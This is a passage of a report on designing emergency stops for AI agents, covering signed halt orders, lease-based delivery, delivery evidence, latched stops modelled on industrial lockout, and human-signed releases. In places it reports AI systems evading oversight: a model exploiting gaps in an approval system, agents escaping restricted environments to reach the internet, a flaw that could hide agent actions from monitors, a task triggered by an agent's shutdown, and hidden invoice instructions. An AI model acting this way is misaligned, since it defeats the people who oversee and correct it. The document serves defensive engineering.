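A hash chain exposes alterations, reordering and the removal of entries from the middle, but not the removal of entries from the end, because the remaining links still match. Farley considers this the most important omission to guard against, since the entry an operator would most like to hide is usually the latest. For instance, if the payment service ignored a halt from 9:00 until 9:20, it could delete everything after 8:59 and present a log that passes every check. If the service also holds the key that signs the entries, it can rewrite the log from any point and sign it again.

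Someone outside the operator's control therefore has to hold a copy of the log, or at least a signed note of its entry count and latest hash. Suppose the payment service logs 240 calls a minute and sends such a note to an auditor every minute. It can delete at most the last 240 entries without detection. With hourly notes, it could delete up to 14,400. If it stores the notes only beside the log, anyone who can delete the log can delete the notes too.

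An operator could also keep two internally consistent logs and show one to the auditor and the other to the bank. To detect this, the auditor and the bank would have to compare what they received. Farley acknowledges that his draft provides no mechanism for this comparison.

The proposals differ in how much outside evidence they require. Morrison and Whiteside require an entry for each action in a separate append-only log, with a receipt proving that the log contains the entry. Howlett uses a hash-chained log in an ordinary database by default and makes recording it on an outside ledger optional. Farley lets the company choose where to send its log.

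Even a complete log with valid signatures doesn't show that a halt order was justified or that any agent obeyed it. Showing that agents obeyed requires separate evidence from the places where they act. Farley makes the same distinction for his receipts, since one that reads "allow" records permission for a tool call and not its execution.

A signature may not show that a person made the decision. In Howlett's worked example, an automatic detector notices unusual transactions, and the organisation's governance module constructs and signs the stop command. The issuer field names only the organisation. An auditor would need another source to find out which employee ordered the stop, or whether any did.

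People can also sign something other than what they think they are signing. Morrison and Whiteside warn that a screen may show an approver a convincing description of the wrong action. In a release, three holders could believe they are restarting one agent when the text they sign covers all 40. Morrison and Whiteside's remedies include generating the description from the same bytes the holder signs, and displaying the main details of the riskiest actions on a screen that the party requesting approval doesn't control.

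### The drafts compared

Morrison and Whiteside's draft governs whether a command may go ahead, while Farley's records what a control decided. Neither defines a halt order.

| | Morrison and Whiteside | Farley |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | agents' commands to industrial equipment | decisions on agents' tool calls |
| Main object | a signed envelope that accompanies the command | a signed receipt for the decision |
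| Human signature | required for the riskiest actions | not required |
| Protection against replay | single-use approvals that expire | a timestamp; a one-time number is optional |
| Latest revision | 31 August 2026 | 29 August 2026 |
| Software | no interoperable implementation of the envelope | 11 listed projects, 8 of them from Farley's own organisations |

Morrison and Whiteside list an emergency stop among the actions their draft covers, but they also say that safety functions need no authorisation. Which rule applies depends on what starts the stop. A turbine's own protection system can trip without authorisation, but an AI agent's request to shut the turbine down is a command like any other and probably needs a named person's signature.

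A designer could combine the two drafts. Farley permits new types of receipt, so his format could carry a halt order, but the designer would have to add the scope, the sequence number and the rule that the halt stays in force. Morrison and Whiteside contribute the single-use rule, the memory that survives a restart and the exemption for safety systems. They also require an enforcement point to report an outcome as unresolved if it has passed on a command and can't determine whether it took effect. A new attempt at a high-risk action then needs a new human decision. This is sensible for a release, but a halt should be repeated freely because sending it twice does no harm.

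*counter-sign* covers part of the release. It describes a request that lists the permitted approvers, the number of signatures required, a time limit and the outcome if time runs out. If a request to release a halt times out, the halt would have to continue.

These are all individual proposals, not standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed. Aylward's had an expiry date of July 30, 2026, and *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, which proposed signed limits on agents' actions and signed receipts for what they execute, has also expired. A limited search in October 2026 found no adopted standard that defines a signed halt for AI agents, though one may exist. Published specifications do cover the components, including the signature algorithms, the canonical form and append-only logs. A company that wanted signed halts now would have to agree on the fields, the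 keys and the meaning of each effect separately with its bank, its payment service and every other organisation expected to obey them.

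## Reaching every running copy and proving that it stopped

A halt order with a valid signature takes effect only once it reaches the enforcement points, and the sender needs a way to confirm that it arrived. The network may be unreliable during an incident because someone has already pulled a cable or the agents themselves have disrupted it.

### Push, check and lease

A company can deliver a stop in three ways. It can push the order to each enforcement point. It can keep a shared "running" or "halted" record that every enforcement point checks before allowing an action. Or it can give each agent a lease that lasts only seconds, and stop the agent by not renewing it.

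Suppose a small gateway stands in front of each of the 40 payment agents and screens its calls.

| | Push | Check before every action | 30-second lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay when the network works | the time one message takes | almost none | up to 30 seconds, plus clock error |
| If the network between operator and gateway is cut | the order doesn't arrive and the agent carries on | the gateway refuses everything or allows everything, depending on its rule | the agent stops when its lease lapses |
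| An agent missing from the operator's list | keeps running | stops, if its calls pass a gateway that checks | stops, if its calls pass a gateway that requires a lease |
| Messages per hour in normal running | none | 14,400 | 14,400, with a renewal every 10 seconds |

Push is fast and uses few resources, but it fails silently and needs a complete list of recipients. Common agent software doesn't help much with either problem. According to *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several agent frameworks, Google's A2A protocol has no command that cancels everything. The operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time, so a task that starts after the list is made keeps running. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, has no stop command, only limits on time and on the number of steps.

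Leases save no messages here, because each agent makes a call every 10 seconds anyway, but they mean that no payment has to wait for an answer from the shared record. Using one lease for each of the 10 hosts would cut the traffic to 3,600 messages an hour, but the operator could no longer stop one agent without stopping its whole host.

### The longest time a lease can take

The longest time from the decision to a complete stop is

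lease length + clock error + longest action already begun.

If the payment company uses 30-second leases, allows 2 seconds for clock error and knows that no call takes longer than 10 seconds, the bound is 30 + 2 + 10 = 42 seconds. If the operator stops all renewals at 9:00:00, just after an agent has renewed, the agent's gateway may let it begin calls until 9:00:32, and a call that begins then may finish as late as 9:00:42. At 4 calls a second, at most 168 calls take effect after the decision, of which 40 were under way at 9:00:00 and 128 began later.

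The bound covers calls, not money. Unless someone also freezes the five-minute queue, the last payment could go out 342 seconds after the decision.

Leases are much older than AI agents, and *Bodega* (Hu, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2025), a design for keeping copies of a database consistent, sets out the usual rule. If the holder of a lease doesn't respond, whoever granted it waits for the lease length plus an allowance for clock drift, and may then treat the lease as expired. The operator can therefore know that a gateway has stopped granting calls without hearing from it, which neither of the other methods allows. The clocks must run at nearly the same speed, but they don't have to show the same time. The gateway should count the lease from the moment it asked for the renewal, because otherwise a slow message would lengthen the lease. If a renewal leaves at 8:59:59 and arrives at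 9:00:20, counting from its arrival adds 21 seconds.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies the idea to sub-agents. A parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds. A sub-agent must include a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service, which checks the heartbeat using a stored public key and its own clock. When the heartbeats stop, every descendant loses access within 40 seconds. This limit applies only to new proofs of identity, not to actions already begun.

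Deochake reports that access ended within the bound for 49 agents on four levels, and that agents made no tool calls after revocation even when hidden instructions had got past their other safeguards. He also claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth tokens, but this compares 40 seconds with a one-hour token. With a five-minute token, the improvement would be about sevenfold. The bigger weakness is that the heartbeats come from the parent agent, so an operator who can't stop the parent can't stop its descendants this way. If a thief copies the parent's signing key, the company must again push a revocation to every service. For the payment agents, a service outside the agents' control should issue the renewals.

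### The dead-man's control

On many trains the driver has to keep a pedal or handle pressed. The brakes come on when the pressure stops, so nobody has to report that the driver has collapsed. A lease works the same way, in that the system stops when it no longer receives a signal.

The train's pedal can fail if an unconscious driver's weight holds it down, which is why many trains also require the driver to respond to an alert at intervals. A script that renews 40 leases all night has a similar flaw, because the renewals prove only that the script is running. If the company wants them to show that someone is watching, it has to make them depend on a person, for instance by having the employee on duty confirm every hour. That confirmation limits how long the agents can run unwatched, but it doesn't shorten the 42 seconds.

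The same mechanism can also work against the operator. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent, so stopping the agent triggers new activity. The operator can prevent this by disabling the task before stopping the agent, which requires a record of everything the agent has set up, stored where the agent cannot access it.

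### Fail closed, and what it costs

A gateway that fails closed refuses every action when it can't reach the shared record or renew a lease. Suppose the server that handles both goes down for ten minutes during normal operation. If the gateway checks the record before every call, all 40 agents stop at once and 2,400 calls have to wait. With 30-second leases renewed every 10 seconds, each agent has at least 20 seconds left when the server fails, so an outage shorter than that doesn't stop any agents. The ten-minute outage still delays about 2,300 calls.

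The alternative is to fail open, letting calls through when the check fails. The agents then keep working through every outage, but anyone able to cause an outage can disable the stop, as with tokens that a service accepts unchecked. If the system fails closed, an attacker who blocks the server can only halt the payments, which is clearly the better risk for a company that pays invoices. For a hospital's emergency calls, failing closed is safe only if human dispatchers can take over within seconds.

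*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compared delivery methods in a simulation of 1,000 gateways in which the operator's notices to 20% of them were blocked. Plain push never reached those gateways. Checking at every request and failing closed reduced availability for legitimate work by 20% and used 600 messages per gateway. Push worked best when combined with a repair route, which lets gateways pass missed notices to each other and read a common log. This combination reached every gateway with about 8 messages each and let through fewer than one forbidden call per gateway on average. When the blocked share rose to 50%, the repair route still worked but exceeded the researchers' preset message limit. The simulation used simplified models of each method, and the repair route did well partly because the simulation did not block it.

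The payment company could easily combine these methods by pushing each halt, which should stop every reachable gateway in about a second, and relying on leases to stop the rest within 42 seconds. ClawForge's vendor blog post *Why AI assistants need a kill switch* describes a similar arrangement, in which regular policy updates deliver the stop and a machine that has been offline too long switches to a restricted mode. A lapsed lease stops a gateway only until renewals resume, so the halt also has to be recorded.

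### Why an acknowledgement doesn't prove a stop

The main published measurement of delivery comes from the same paper. Liu and colleagues rented 16 Amazon servers and placed four gateways under each of two receivers, programs that accept revocation notices and pass them on. The researchers revoked a session and then sent 225 calls through the gateways, which refused all of them. Next they blocked the link between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, but all 112 calls assigned to its gateways took effect. The researchers ran this 30 times on each of two separately built sets of servers and got the same count every time. About half of the calls took effect because the researchers had cut off half of the gateways, so the result doesn't indicate how often such faults happen in practice.

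Another test used an agent that could choose its next step freely, running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 more calls over 17 runs, and the gateways refused every one. When the revocation notice got stuck at the receiver, the agent made 344 calls over 18 runs and changed files or database records 145 times. The refusals seem to have led the agent to give up early.

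The rule for deciding when a revocation is complete therefore matters a great deal. Researchers constructed eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that accepted the receiver's stored notice as completion was wrong in seven. A rule that waited for a receipt from every gateway was wrong in five, mostly because calls had taken effect anyway or because nobody had checked whether they had. Only a rule that also checked the effects was right in all eight. Because the cases were constructed, they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is.

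Checking each system separately can mislead as well. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example that also applies to the payment company. The invoice-matching program correctly reports that nothing is waiting to go out, then sends an instruction. Before that instruction arrives, the payment service correctly reports that it has received nothing. To catch this, the company has to match what one side sent against what the other received. Where evidence is missing, Zhu and Wang call the result "indeterminate", and it does not become a success after a longer wait.

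Their small test used no outside services. An already scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the work and in one that only withdrew the authority to start more. A barrier added at the point of action rejected it in two other runs, and also held in one run after a restart and in another against a leftover process. These seven runs demonstrate the mechanism but don't establish how reliable it would be in a real deployment.

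Even a local "cancelled" status may be wrong for reasons the operator can't see. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the stop controls of agent frameworks. A tool written as an asynchronous Python function stopped cleanly, while the same tool on a separate thread kept running after it was cancelled. In Node, which runs JavaScript, even the asynchronous version kept running. All four framework designs that can hold an action for human approval let parallel actions go ahead during the wait, so a rejection came too late to stop those actions.

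### The draft on control delivery evidence

An Internet-Draft from August 2026 deals with exactly this gap between sending a stop and knowing that it worked. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, separates six facts:

1. Someone, or some policy, decided on the stop.
2. The issuer created and emitted the order.
3. The order left the last system that the issuer controls.
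4. The intended enforcement point received it and matched it to the order sent.
5. The enforcement point applied or refused it.
6. An observer saw the intended effect.

Evidence for one of these facts doesn't establish the next. For example, a "message accepted" reply from a network relay is evidence for the third fact but not for the fourth.

For the fifth fact, the draft requires at least four possible outcomes. "Applied" means the enforcement point reports that it carried out the order. "Refused" means it deliberately did not. "No effect" means it processed the order but nothing changed, perhaps because the agent had already finished. "Unknown" covers everything the enforcement point can't determine. Nobody may record an order as "applied" without a report of its outcome.

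Delivery has seven dispositions, which the draft keeps separate from the outcomes:

| Disposition | Meaning | Example at the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | the enforcement point's record matches the order in identifier and content | gateway 1 logs H-17 with the right hash |
| Explicit failure | someone recorded a definite failure | a relay reports that it rejected the order to gateway 8 |
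| Unconfirmed | no matching record by the deadline | gateway 12 has sent nothing by 9:05 |
| Substitution | same identifier, different content | gateway 27 logs H-17 with another hash |
| Conflict | records contradict each other and no rule settles which is right | two logs from gateway 30 disagree |
| Invalid | the order or a required record is malformed or fails verification | a receipt has a bad signature |
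| Indeterminate | the evidence falls short for some reason other than silence | nobody can tell which gateway sent a receipt |

Every order gets exactly one disposition, so the seven counts must add up to the number of orders sent:

orders = confirmed + explicit failures + unconfirmed + substitutions + conflicts + invalid + indeterminate.

This is an individual draft without the IETF's endorsement. It doesn't define a message format or what "stop" means, so two companies could follow it and still disagree about what a gateway should do. The software Abak lists is his own and experimental, and he says it doesn't establish delivery in any deployed system.

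### Forty orders and four loose ends

At 9:00 the payment company sends one halt order to each of its 40 gateways, with a deadline of 9:05 for the records. The count is

40 = 36 confirmed + 0 + 3 unconfirmed + 1 substitution + 0 + 0 + 0.

The company has to finalize the list of 40 before it looks at the replies. If it built the list from the replies, the list would have only 37 orders, and the company could report 36 of 37.

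The replies show that 36 gateways had received the correct order by 9:05. Confirming that 36 agents have stopped would also require reports of "applied" and someone who saw the calls stop. The three missing replies don't prove that those orders failed to arrive, since a gateway may have received its order and lost the connection before replying. The evidence therefore doesn't justify announcing that "the payment agents are off".

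Until it knows more, the company should treat the four agents as running. Together they make 24 calls a minute, or 120 by the 9:05 deadline, so it shouldn't wait until then to act. It can ask the payment service to refuse their credentials and can withhold their leases, which should end their calls by 9:00:42 if the gateways are working. Meanwhile, it resends the three unconfirmed orders with the same identifiers. If a late record arrives for one of them, the company can mark that order "confirmed" in a new report, but it should keep the old report to show what people knew at 9:05.

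The company should investigate the substitution rather than just resend the order. Signatures make it hard to alter an order in transit, so most likely someone changed the scope and sent the new version under the old identifier by mistake. But a stolen key could produce the same record. The company should save both versions, send a fresh order with a new identifier by another route, and inspect the gateway.

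In a revision of September 4, 2026, Abak counts each pair of order and target instead of each order. One order to 40 gateways then creates 40 obligations, and a receipt from one gateway can't stand in for another. Working out who has to receive the order becomes a seventh fact, which closes a loophole. If a typing error makes the scope match no agents, there are no deliveries to confirm, so none can be missing. The revision requires a report to list such an order separately, with the reason it had no targets.

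The revision also separates the count of confirmations from any claim based on it. All 40 gateways might confirm while another agent reaches the payment service by a route that nobody listed. The company could then say that every listed gateway had received the order, but not that it had covered every route. A stop also doesn't undo what happened before it took effect, so a payment that reached the bank a second before a gateway applied the halt doesn't count as blocked.

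### Who confirms that the agents stopped

An agent's report that it has stopped is unreliable evidence, since the agent may be faulty, or its harness may report "stopped" while a script it started is still running. The gateway's report is also unreliable, because the gateway can correctly report that it applied the halt even when the rule it installed doesn't match the agent's calls or the calls bypass the gateway.

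Abak therefore requires that an observer claiming to corroborate the stop be independent of both the issuer and the enforcement point. A different process name or signing key doesn't make the observer independent if the same administrator can rewrite its records. At the payment company, the payment service's log of incoming instructions would work if the agents and the gateways' administrators can't edit it. If the payment service is itself the enforcement point, the company needs the bank's records instead. Liu and colleagues followed the same principle when they counted changed files and database rows and ignored the gateways' reports.

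The observer's statement also needs to specify which agents and what period it covers, such as "no instruction from agents 1 to 40 arrived between 9:00:42 and 9:10". An agent normally makes 6 calls a minute, so more than nine minutes of silence is good evidence that it has stopped. The same silence would be much weaker evidence at night, when there may be no invoices to pay. A harmless test payment through each gateway is better evidence, because the observer can see a refusal.

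### Drills

A bound of 42 seconds depends on assumptions about clocks, call lengths and lists. Stopping the agents on purpose tests these assumptions, and ClawForge advises running this test on a regular schedule, as companies do with backups.

The payment company might run a drill by having its agents send small payments to an account it owns, issuing a real halt, and reading the time of the last instruction from the payment service's log. Suppose 39 agents stop sending instructions within 1 second, and the last one, whose gateway had lost its link to the operator, stops after 38 seconds. The average is under 2 seconds, but the stopping time is 38 seconds, because the faulty agent could be the slow one. Timing both the start and the end with one clock helps, because a 2-second difference between two clocks would be larger than a 1-second result. Liu and colleagues kept the clocks on their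 16 servers within 10 milliseconds of each other.

The drill should also include failures, such as a gateway cut off from the operator, a shared record that is down, and an agent that somebody started without telling the operator. Drills run only with a healthy network and a complete list of agents measure only how well the operator can push the stop command to them.

Published stop times often don't measure how long an order takes to reach every running copy. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway offered attacking agents a decoy credential and revoked any agent that used it. It cut off three agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the decoy, and refused their 58 later requests while other agents kept their access. Those seconds were mostly the time the agents took to use the decoy, since revocation followed at once. The decoy also caught a legitimate agent that had the correct key but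 used the "leaked" one anyway. Blycha and colleagues report NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. That figure is for a local reaction, whereas an order to 40 gateways has to travel much further.

Twelve successful monthly drills in a row can't rule out a stop that fails one time in five, because even a stop that fails 22% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing them all. A year of successful weekly drills would lower the failure rate that can't be ruled out to about 6%. That would take 52 interruptions, but most could cover a few agents at a quiet hour.

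## Holding the stop until a human releases it

A latched stop stays in force until an authorised person releases it. At 9:00 the payment company halts its 40 agents, and within a minute every gateway refuses their calls. If the stop is latched, it still holds after a host reboots at 9:20, an engineer deploys a new version of the harness at 10:00, and the scheduler launches its usual batch of agents the next morning.

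### Manual reset on machines

The red stop button on a machine stays in when someone pushes it. ISO (2006) made this mechanical latching compulsory, along with manual reset, in the second edition of its emergency-stop standard. A person has to release the button deliberately, usually by twisting or pulling it. In the current edition, ISO adds that the reset "shall not initiate machine start up", so someone has to give a separate command to start the machine.

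IDEC, which makes stop switches, quotes another ISO rule, which requires a machine's instructions to tell users to look for the reason for the stop before they disengage the button. *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, advice from the safety equipment maker Pilz, says that a control centre may not reset the stop for a whole plant. Someone has to remove the hazard and then reset the stop at the button that started it. Where that person can't see the whole area, the designer can add more reset controls. Nobody can see 40 payment agents from one place, so the people releasing them have to rely on records from the gateways and the payment service.

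In software, a latch may depend on a setting. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes a program block for emergency stops in which the engineer chooses whether an automatic restart or a restart inhibit follows the release of the button.

### Lockout

ISO doesn't count an emergency stop as protection against unexpected start-up. A mechanic may have an arm inside the machine when a colleague who can't see them resets the button and starts the machine.

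US workplaces guard against this with lockout, under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, 29 CFR 1910.147. Before servicing a machine, workers must cut off its energy at a disconnect switch, valve or similar device and lock that device in the off position. Locking a push button isn't enough, because the button only acts on the control circuit. A harness set to "paused" resembles the push button, while a gateway that refuses the agents' calls is closer to the disconnect switch.

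Each lock must identify the worker who fitted it. When a group services a machine, every worker adds a personal lock to a shared device and takes it off when finished, so the machine can't start while anyone is still at work. Normally only the worker who fitted a lock may remove it. If that worker is away, the employer may have the lock removed under a documented procedure that is equally safe. The employer must at least:

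1. verify that the worker is not at the site;
2. make all reasonable efforts to tell the worker that the lock is off;
3. make sure that the worker knows this before starting work there again.

The payment company's rule lets any three of five key holders release a halt, even while other people are still working on the stopped system. Personal locks would prevent this. Suppose a security analyst is copying evidence, an engineer is repairing the harness and a clerk is sorting out half-finished payments when three key holders agree to release the agents. If each of these workers had placed a hold that normally only they can lift, the gateways would keep refusing calls until all three workers had finished. The company could require both the signatures and the removal of every hold, with a procedure like OSHA's for removing the clerk's hold if she goes on holiday without lifting it.

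OSHA also allows warning tags in some cases, but cautions that they "may evoke a false sense of security" because they don't physically hold anything. A staff chat message asking people not to restart the payment agents is like one of these tags. US federal shipyard rules, published online in the eCFR, require a log of who applied and who removed each lock, and when. The company could keep the same kind of log for its holds.

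### Storing the stop

In software, a stored record such as "halt H-17 is in force" serves as the button that stays pressed in. A component reads this record before it allows an action. Where the company stores the record determines what the halt survives.

| Where the record is | The harness crashes and restarts | The company deploys a new version | Someone starts a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
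| in the session's memory | lost | lost | absent |
| in a file inside the agent's container | lost if the restart creates a fresh container | lost | kept in the same container |
| in the settings deployed with the harness | kept | lost if the new settings omit it | kept |
| in durable storage that the gateway reads | kept | kept | kept |

A durable stop record helps only if the gateway reads it at start-up, before accepting any call. If the gateway can't read the record, it should fail closed.

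An empty halt record is more dangerous than an unreadable one because a gateway may treat it as permission to run. Suppose a technician replaces a gateway's failed disk at 9:30. The gateway starts with no record of H-17 and, if it treats an empty list as "no halts", lets the agents resume. A new gateway should therefore start in the halted state and wait for a signed list of the halts in force. Restoring a backup can also erase a halt. If the company restores its database at 11:00 from a copy made at 8:00, a halt issued at 9:00 will be missing. The gateway can detect this by comparing the restored list with a separate log, and it should keep the halt in force if the two disagree.

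### Circuit breakers reset themselves

Many programs already contain a different kind of stop, called a circuit breaker, which protects them from a service that has begun to fail. After five errors in a row, for example, the breaker "opens" and blocks further calls. A minute later it lets one trial request through. If the request succeeds, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes; otherwise it waits again. The name comes from the device in a household fuse box, but the household device normally stays off until a person resets it.

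A circuit breaker should close automatically after an ordinary outage, so that requests can resume without waiting for a person. But the trial only shows that requests work. If an agent has been paying the wrong supplier, the trial payment goes through and the breaker closes. A circuit breaker can therefore start an emergency stop, for instance when an agent exceeds a spending limit, but it shouldn't be able to end one.

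### Tying the release to a person

Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* cites a machine-safety standard that puts the reset control outside the danger area. The equivalent for an AI agent is to keep the reset control outside any system the agent can operate. An agent that controls an employee's browser can click "approve" as easily as the employee can. A key stored on a phone or a hardware token is harder for the agent to use if the device signs only after the holder enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint.

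The holder should sign the exact text of the release, which should specify the halt's identifier, a deadline, the agents to restart and the version of the harness they will run. If an engineer changes the harness after the signing, the signature no longer covers the version about to start. The person who requests a release of all 40 agents shouldn't be one of the three key holders who sign it.

Three Internet-Drafts describe parts of such a release, though none was written for lifting an emergency stop. All three are individual proposals. Two are labelled "Standards Track", but that is only the status their authors hope for.

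*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes the closest design to a latch. When a case needs human judgement, the program that governs the agent puts the agent's session on hold and rejects every action that would change anything. The agent can still read and plan. The hold normally lasts until a designated person signs one of four decisions: approve, approve with conditions, order a different action or terminate the session. The person can also defer once to extend the deadline. If nobody answers, the request goes to the next person on a list, and when the list runs out the system suspends or ends the session.

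Sato also permits automatic approval after a missed deadline in some cases, but never for actions classed as high-value or where policy itself called for a human. An emergency stop can't allow this at all, because an attacker could then lift it by keeping people from their phones. The draft also requires a written safety reason to terminate a session but not to approve the action, which is the reverse of what an emergency needs. The harm is limited because the session is already on hold while the person writes.

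In *counter-sign*, an agent may propose an action but never authorise it. Approvers sign with keys that the coordinating service doesn't hold, so a compromised service can delay an approval but can't forge the signatures of several approvers. The weak point is that the agent writes the request, including the list of permitted approvers, so an enforcement point that relied on that list would let the agent choose its own approvers.

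*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) closes this gap. The verifier must check the approvers against a set chosen independently of whoever presents the request. Each approval covers one exact action at one service, can be used only once, and expires (after 15 minutes in the draft's example). If the verifier can't check something it needs, such as the current policy, the result is "indeterminate", which never counts as approval.

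| | Sato | *counter-sign* | Schrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person decides on | a session on hold | a request signed by the agent | one exact action |
| If nobody answers | next person, then suspend or terminate; automatic approval in limited cases | a signed default, "reject" in both examples | the request expires |
| Several approvers at once | no, one decision settles it | yes | yes |
| What links a key to a person | a registry of designated people | a registry attested by the organisation's root key | a directory signed by the organisation's key |

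All three depend on the last row. A valid signature shows that someone or something used a particular key. Schrock concedes that the directory links the key to a named person, and that his format does not cover how strong that link is. Whoever controls the directory can add their own key under the finance director's name and sign a release that passes every check. He therefore requires either that the organisation, not the company running the approval service, sign the directory, or that a second party vouch for each new entry. *counter-sign* likewise keeps the registry's key separate from the coordinating service's, but leaves the compromise of an approver's device out of scope.

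Schrock also acknowledges that two approvers may collude, that one person may have enrolled twice, and that someone may sign under coercion. In any of these cases, the receipt shows whose keys were used, which helps an investigation but doesn't keep the agents stopped.

### What to establish before the release

Before workers remove their locks, OSHA requires a check that the machine is intact and that everyone is clear of it. The equivalent check for agents covers what went wrong and what could still go wrong.

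If the payment company finds that one agent read an invoice containing hidden instructions to change suppliers' bank details, it might fix the cause by letting only people change those details. It then needs to know how far the damage reaches: which other agents read the same invoice, what they paid afterwards, and whether any of them started a script or a sub-agent.

The release process has to replace every credential the agent could have copied, because reactivating an old token would also reactivate an attacker's copy of it. Before anyone rebuilds the hosts, an analyst should save the logs, the agent's stored notes and the contents of its container, since a clean rebuild would destroy them.

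If nobody finds the cause, the company has to choose between keeping the agents off and restarting them with fewer permissions. For instance, it could let them pay only suppliers it has paid before, up to a small limit.

Even when staff know the cause, the repair may not work, which is a reason to restart the agents in stages. Suppose staff need five minutes to notice new wrong payments and stop the agents again. They would then have 30 calls to check if one agent was running, compared with 1,200 if all 40 were.

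However, a staged restart is slow to reveal rare faults. If the fault appears in one call in 1,000, a single agent has about a 70% chance of working for an hour, or 360 calls, without showing it. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the company needs about 3,000 calls, which would take one agent more than eight hours. If the company runs one agent for the first hour and then the 4 agents on one host, it reaches 3,000 calls in just under three hours.

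OSHA's rule for testing a machine during repairs is a good model for the first stage. Workers clear the area, take off the locks and run the test. Then they cut the power and put the locks back before continuing with the repair. A trial release could likewise let one agent run for an hour. The halt would then apply to it again unless the key holders had signed the full release.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

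AI companies also stop and restart their own work. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model designed for long tasks after incidents showed how such a model can learn what an approval system fails to catch and use those gaps to get around it. The company turned the failures into tests and built monitoring that examines whole sequences of actions.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way to execute code and assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

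In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the condition the company set itself, that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead of those risks". OpenAI used the two weeks to harden its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. When it made the announcement, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluation. OpenAI was therefore restarting in stages, but its condition has no threshold that an outsider could check.

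OpenAI also set a more precise rule for later alarms. When its monitoring flags an activity, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but 30 minutes is a long time in an emergency.

The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company made the necessary fixes, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes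 frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the new offline training environments.

Outside checks were incomplete at that point. On October 22, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

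OpenAI did much of what a careful release requires. It looked for causes, made repairs, tested them and, in August, restarted in steps. But no separate authority controlled the release. OpenAI itself decided to stop, set the conditions for resuming, judged whether it had met them and resumed. With Fable 5, by contrast, the government had to lift its controls before Anthropic could restore access. Factories also reset their own stop buttons, but under rules that an inspector can enforce.

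This matters because pausing is expensive and rivals may not pause. OpenAI told reporters that it had "incurred great cost", and its new monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing power than the monitored work alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its own safeguards, and that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings. According to the technology news site tbreak, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's announcement "the case for safety by press release". That seems too harsh on the work itself, since the September tests found real ways out. But outsiders would have had little way of knowing if OpenAI had resumed a week too early.

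### The cost of a latch

When a stop is hard to lift, people need stronger evidence to justify ordering it. Suppose a clerk stops the agents whenever the expected harm from wrong payments exceeds the harm from the delay. If a release takes half an hour, she might stop them when she sees a 2% chance that payments are going wrong. If a release takes 12 hours and the harm from the delay grows in proportion, to 24 times as much, she should wait until the chance is 48%. By then the agents may have paid a lot of money to the wrong people.

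Some physical emergency stop buttons need a key to unlatch, which prevents careless resets. But people leave the key in the button, and someone who hits it in an emergency can injure a hand. According to IDEC, ISO now advises against such buttons. IDEC's alternative is a switch that workers can padlock only after someone has pressed it, so the lock can't prevent anyone from pressing it.

The payment company can apply the same principle by putting every safeguard on the release rather than the stop. One signature is already enough to stop the agents, and the company shouldn't require a written justification or punish anyone for an honest false alarm. It can shorten the release without weakening it by keeping enough key holders on call, practising the release during drills and recording how long it takes. It can also accept one signature for restarting a single agent, and give clerks a way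 to pay urgent invoices by hand while the agents are stopped.

A latch also loses its value if people release it without reviewing the request. If the company latches every minor correction, its key holders will sign several releases a day and soon stop reading them. Schrock recommends reserving human signatures for rare, high-risk actions, and tracking how quickly approvers sign and how often they refuse. If three holders routinely approve a restart of all 40 agents within seconds of the request, they are probably not checking the cause, the credentials or the scope.

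## Placing the stop where the system cannot change it

Requiring three signatures for a release achieves nothing if an agent can edit the program that checks them, so designers have to decide where to put the stop. Computer security and plant safety both have long-standing rules for this.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 James Anderson wrote a security study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. The study describes a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or a device. It has to meet three conditions:

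- Every attempt goes through the check.
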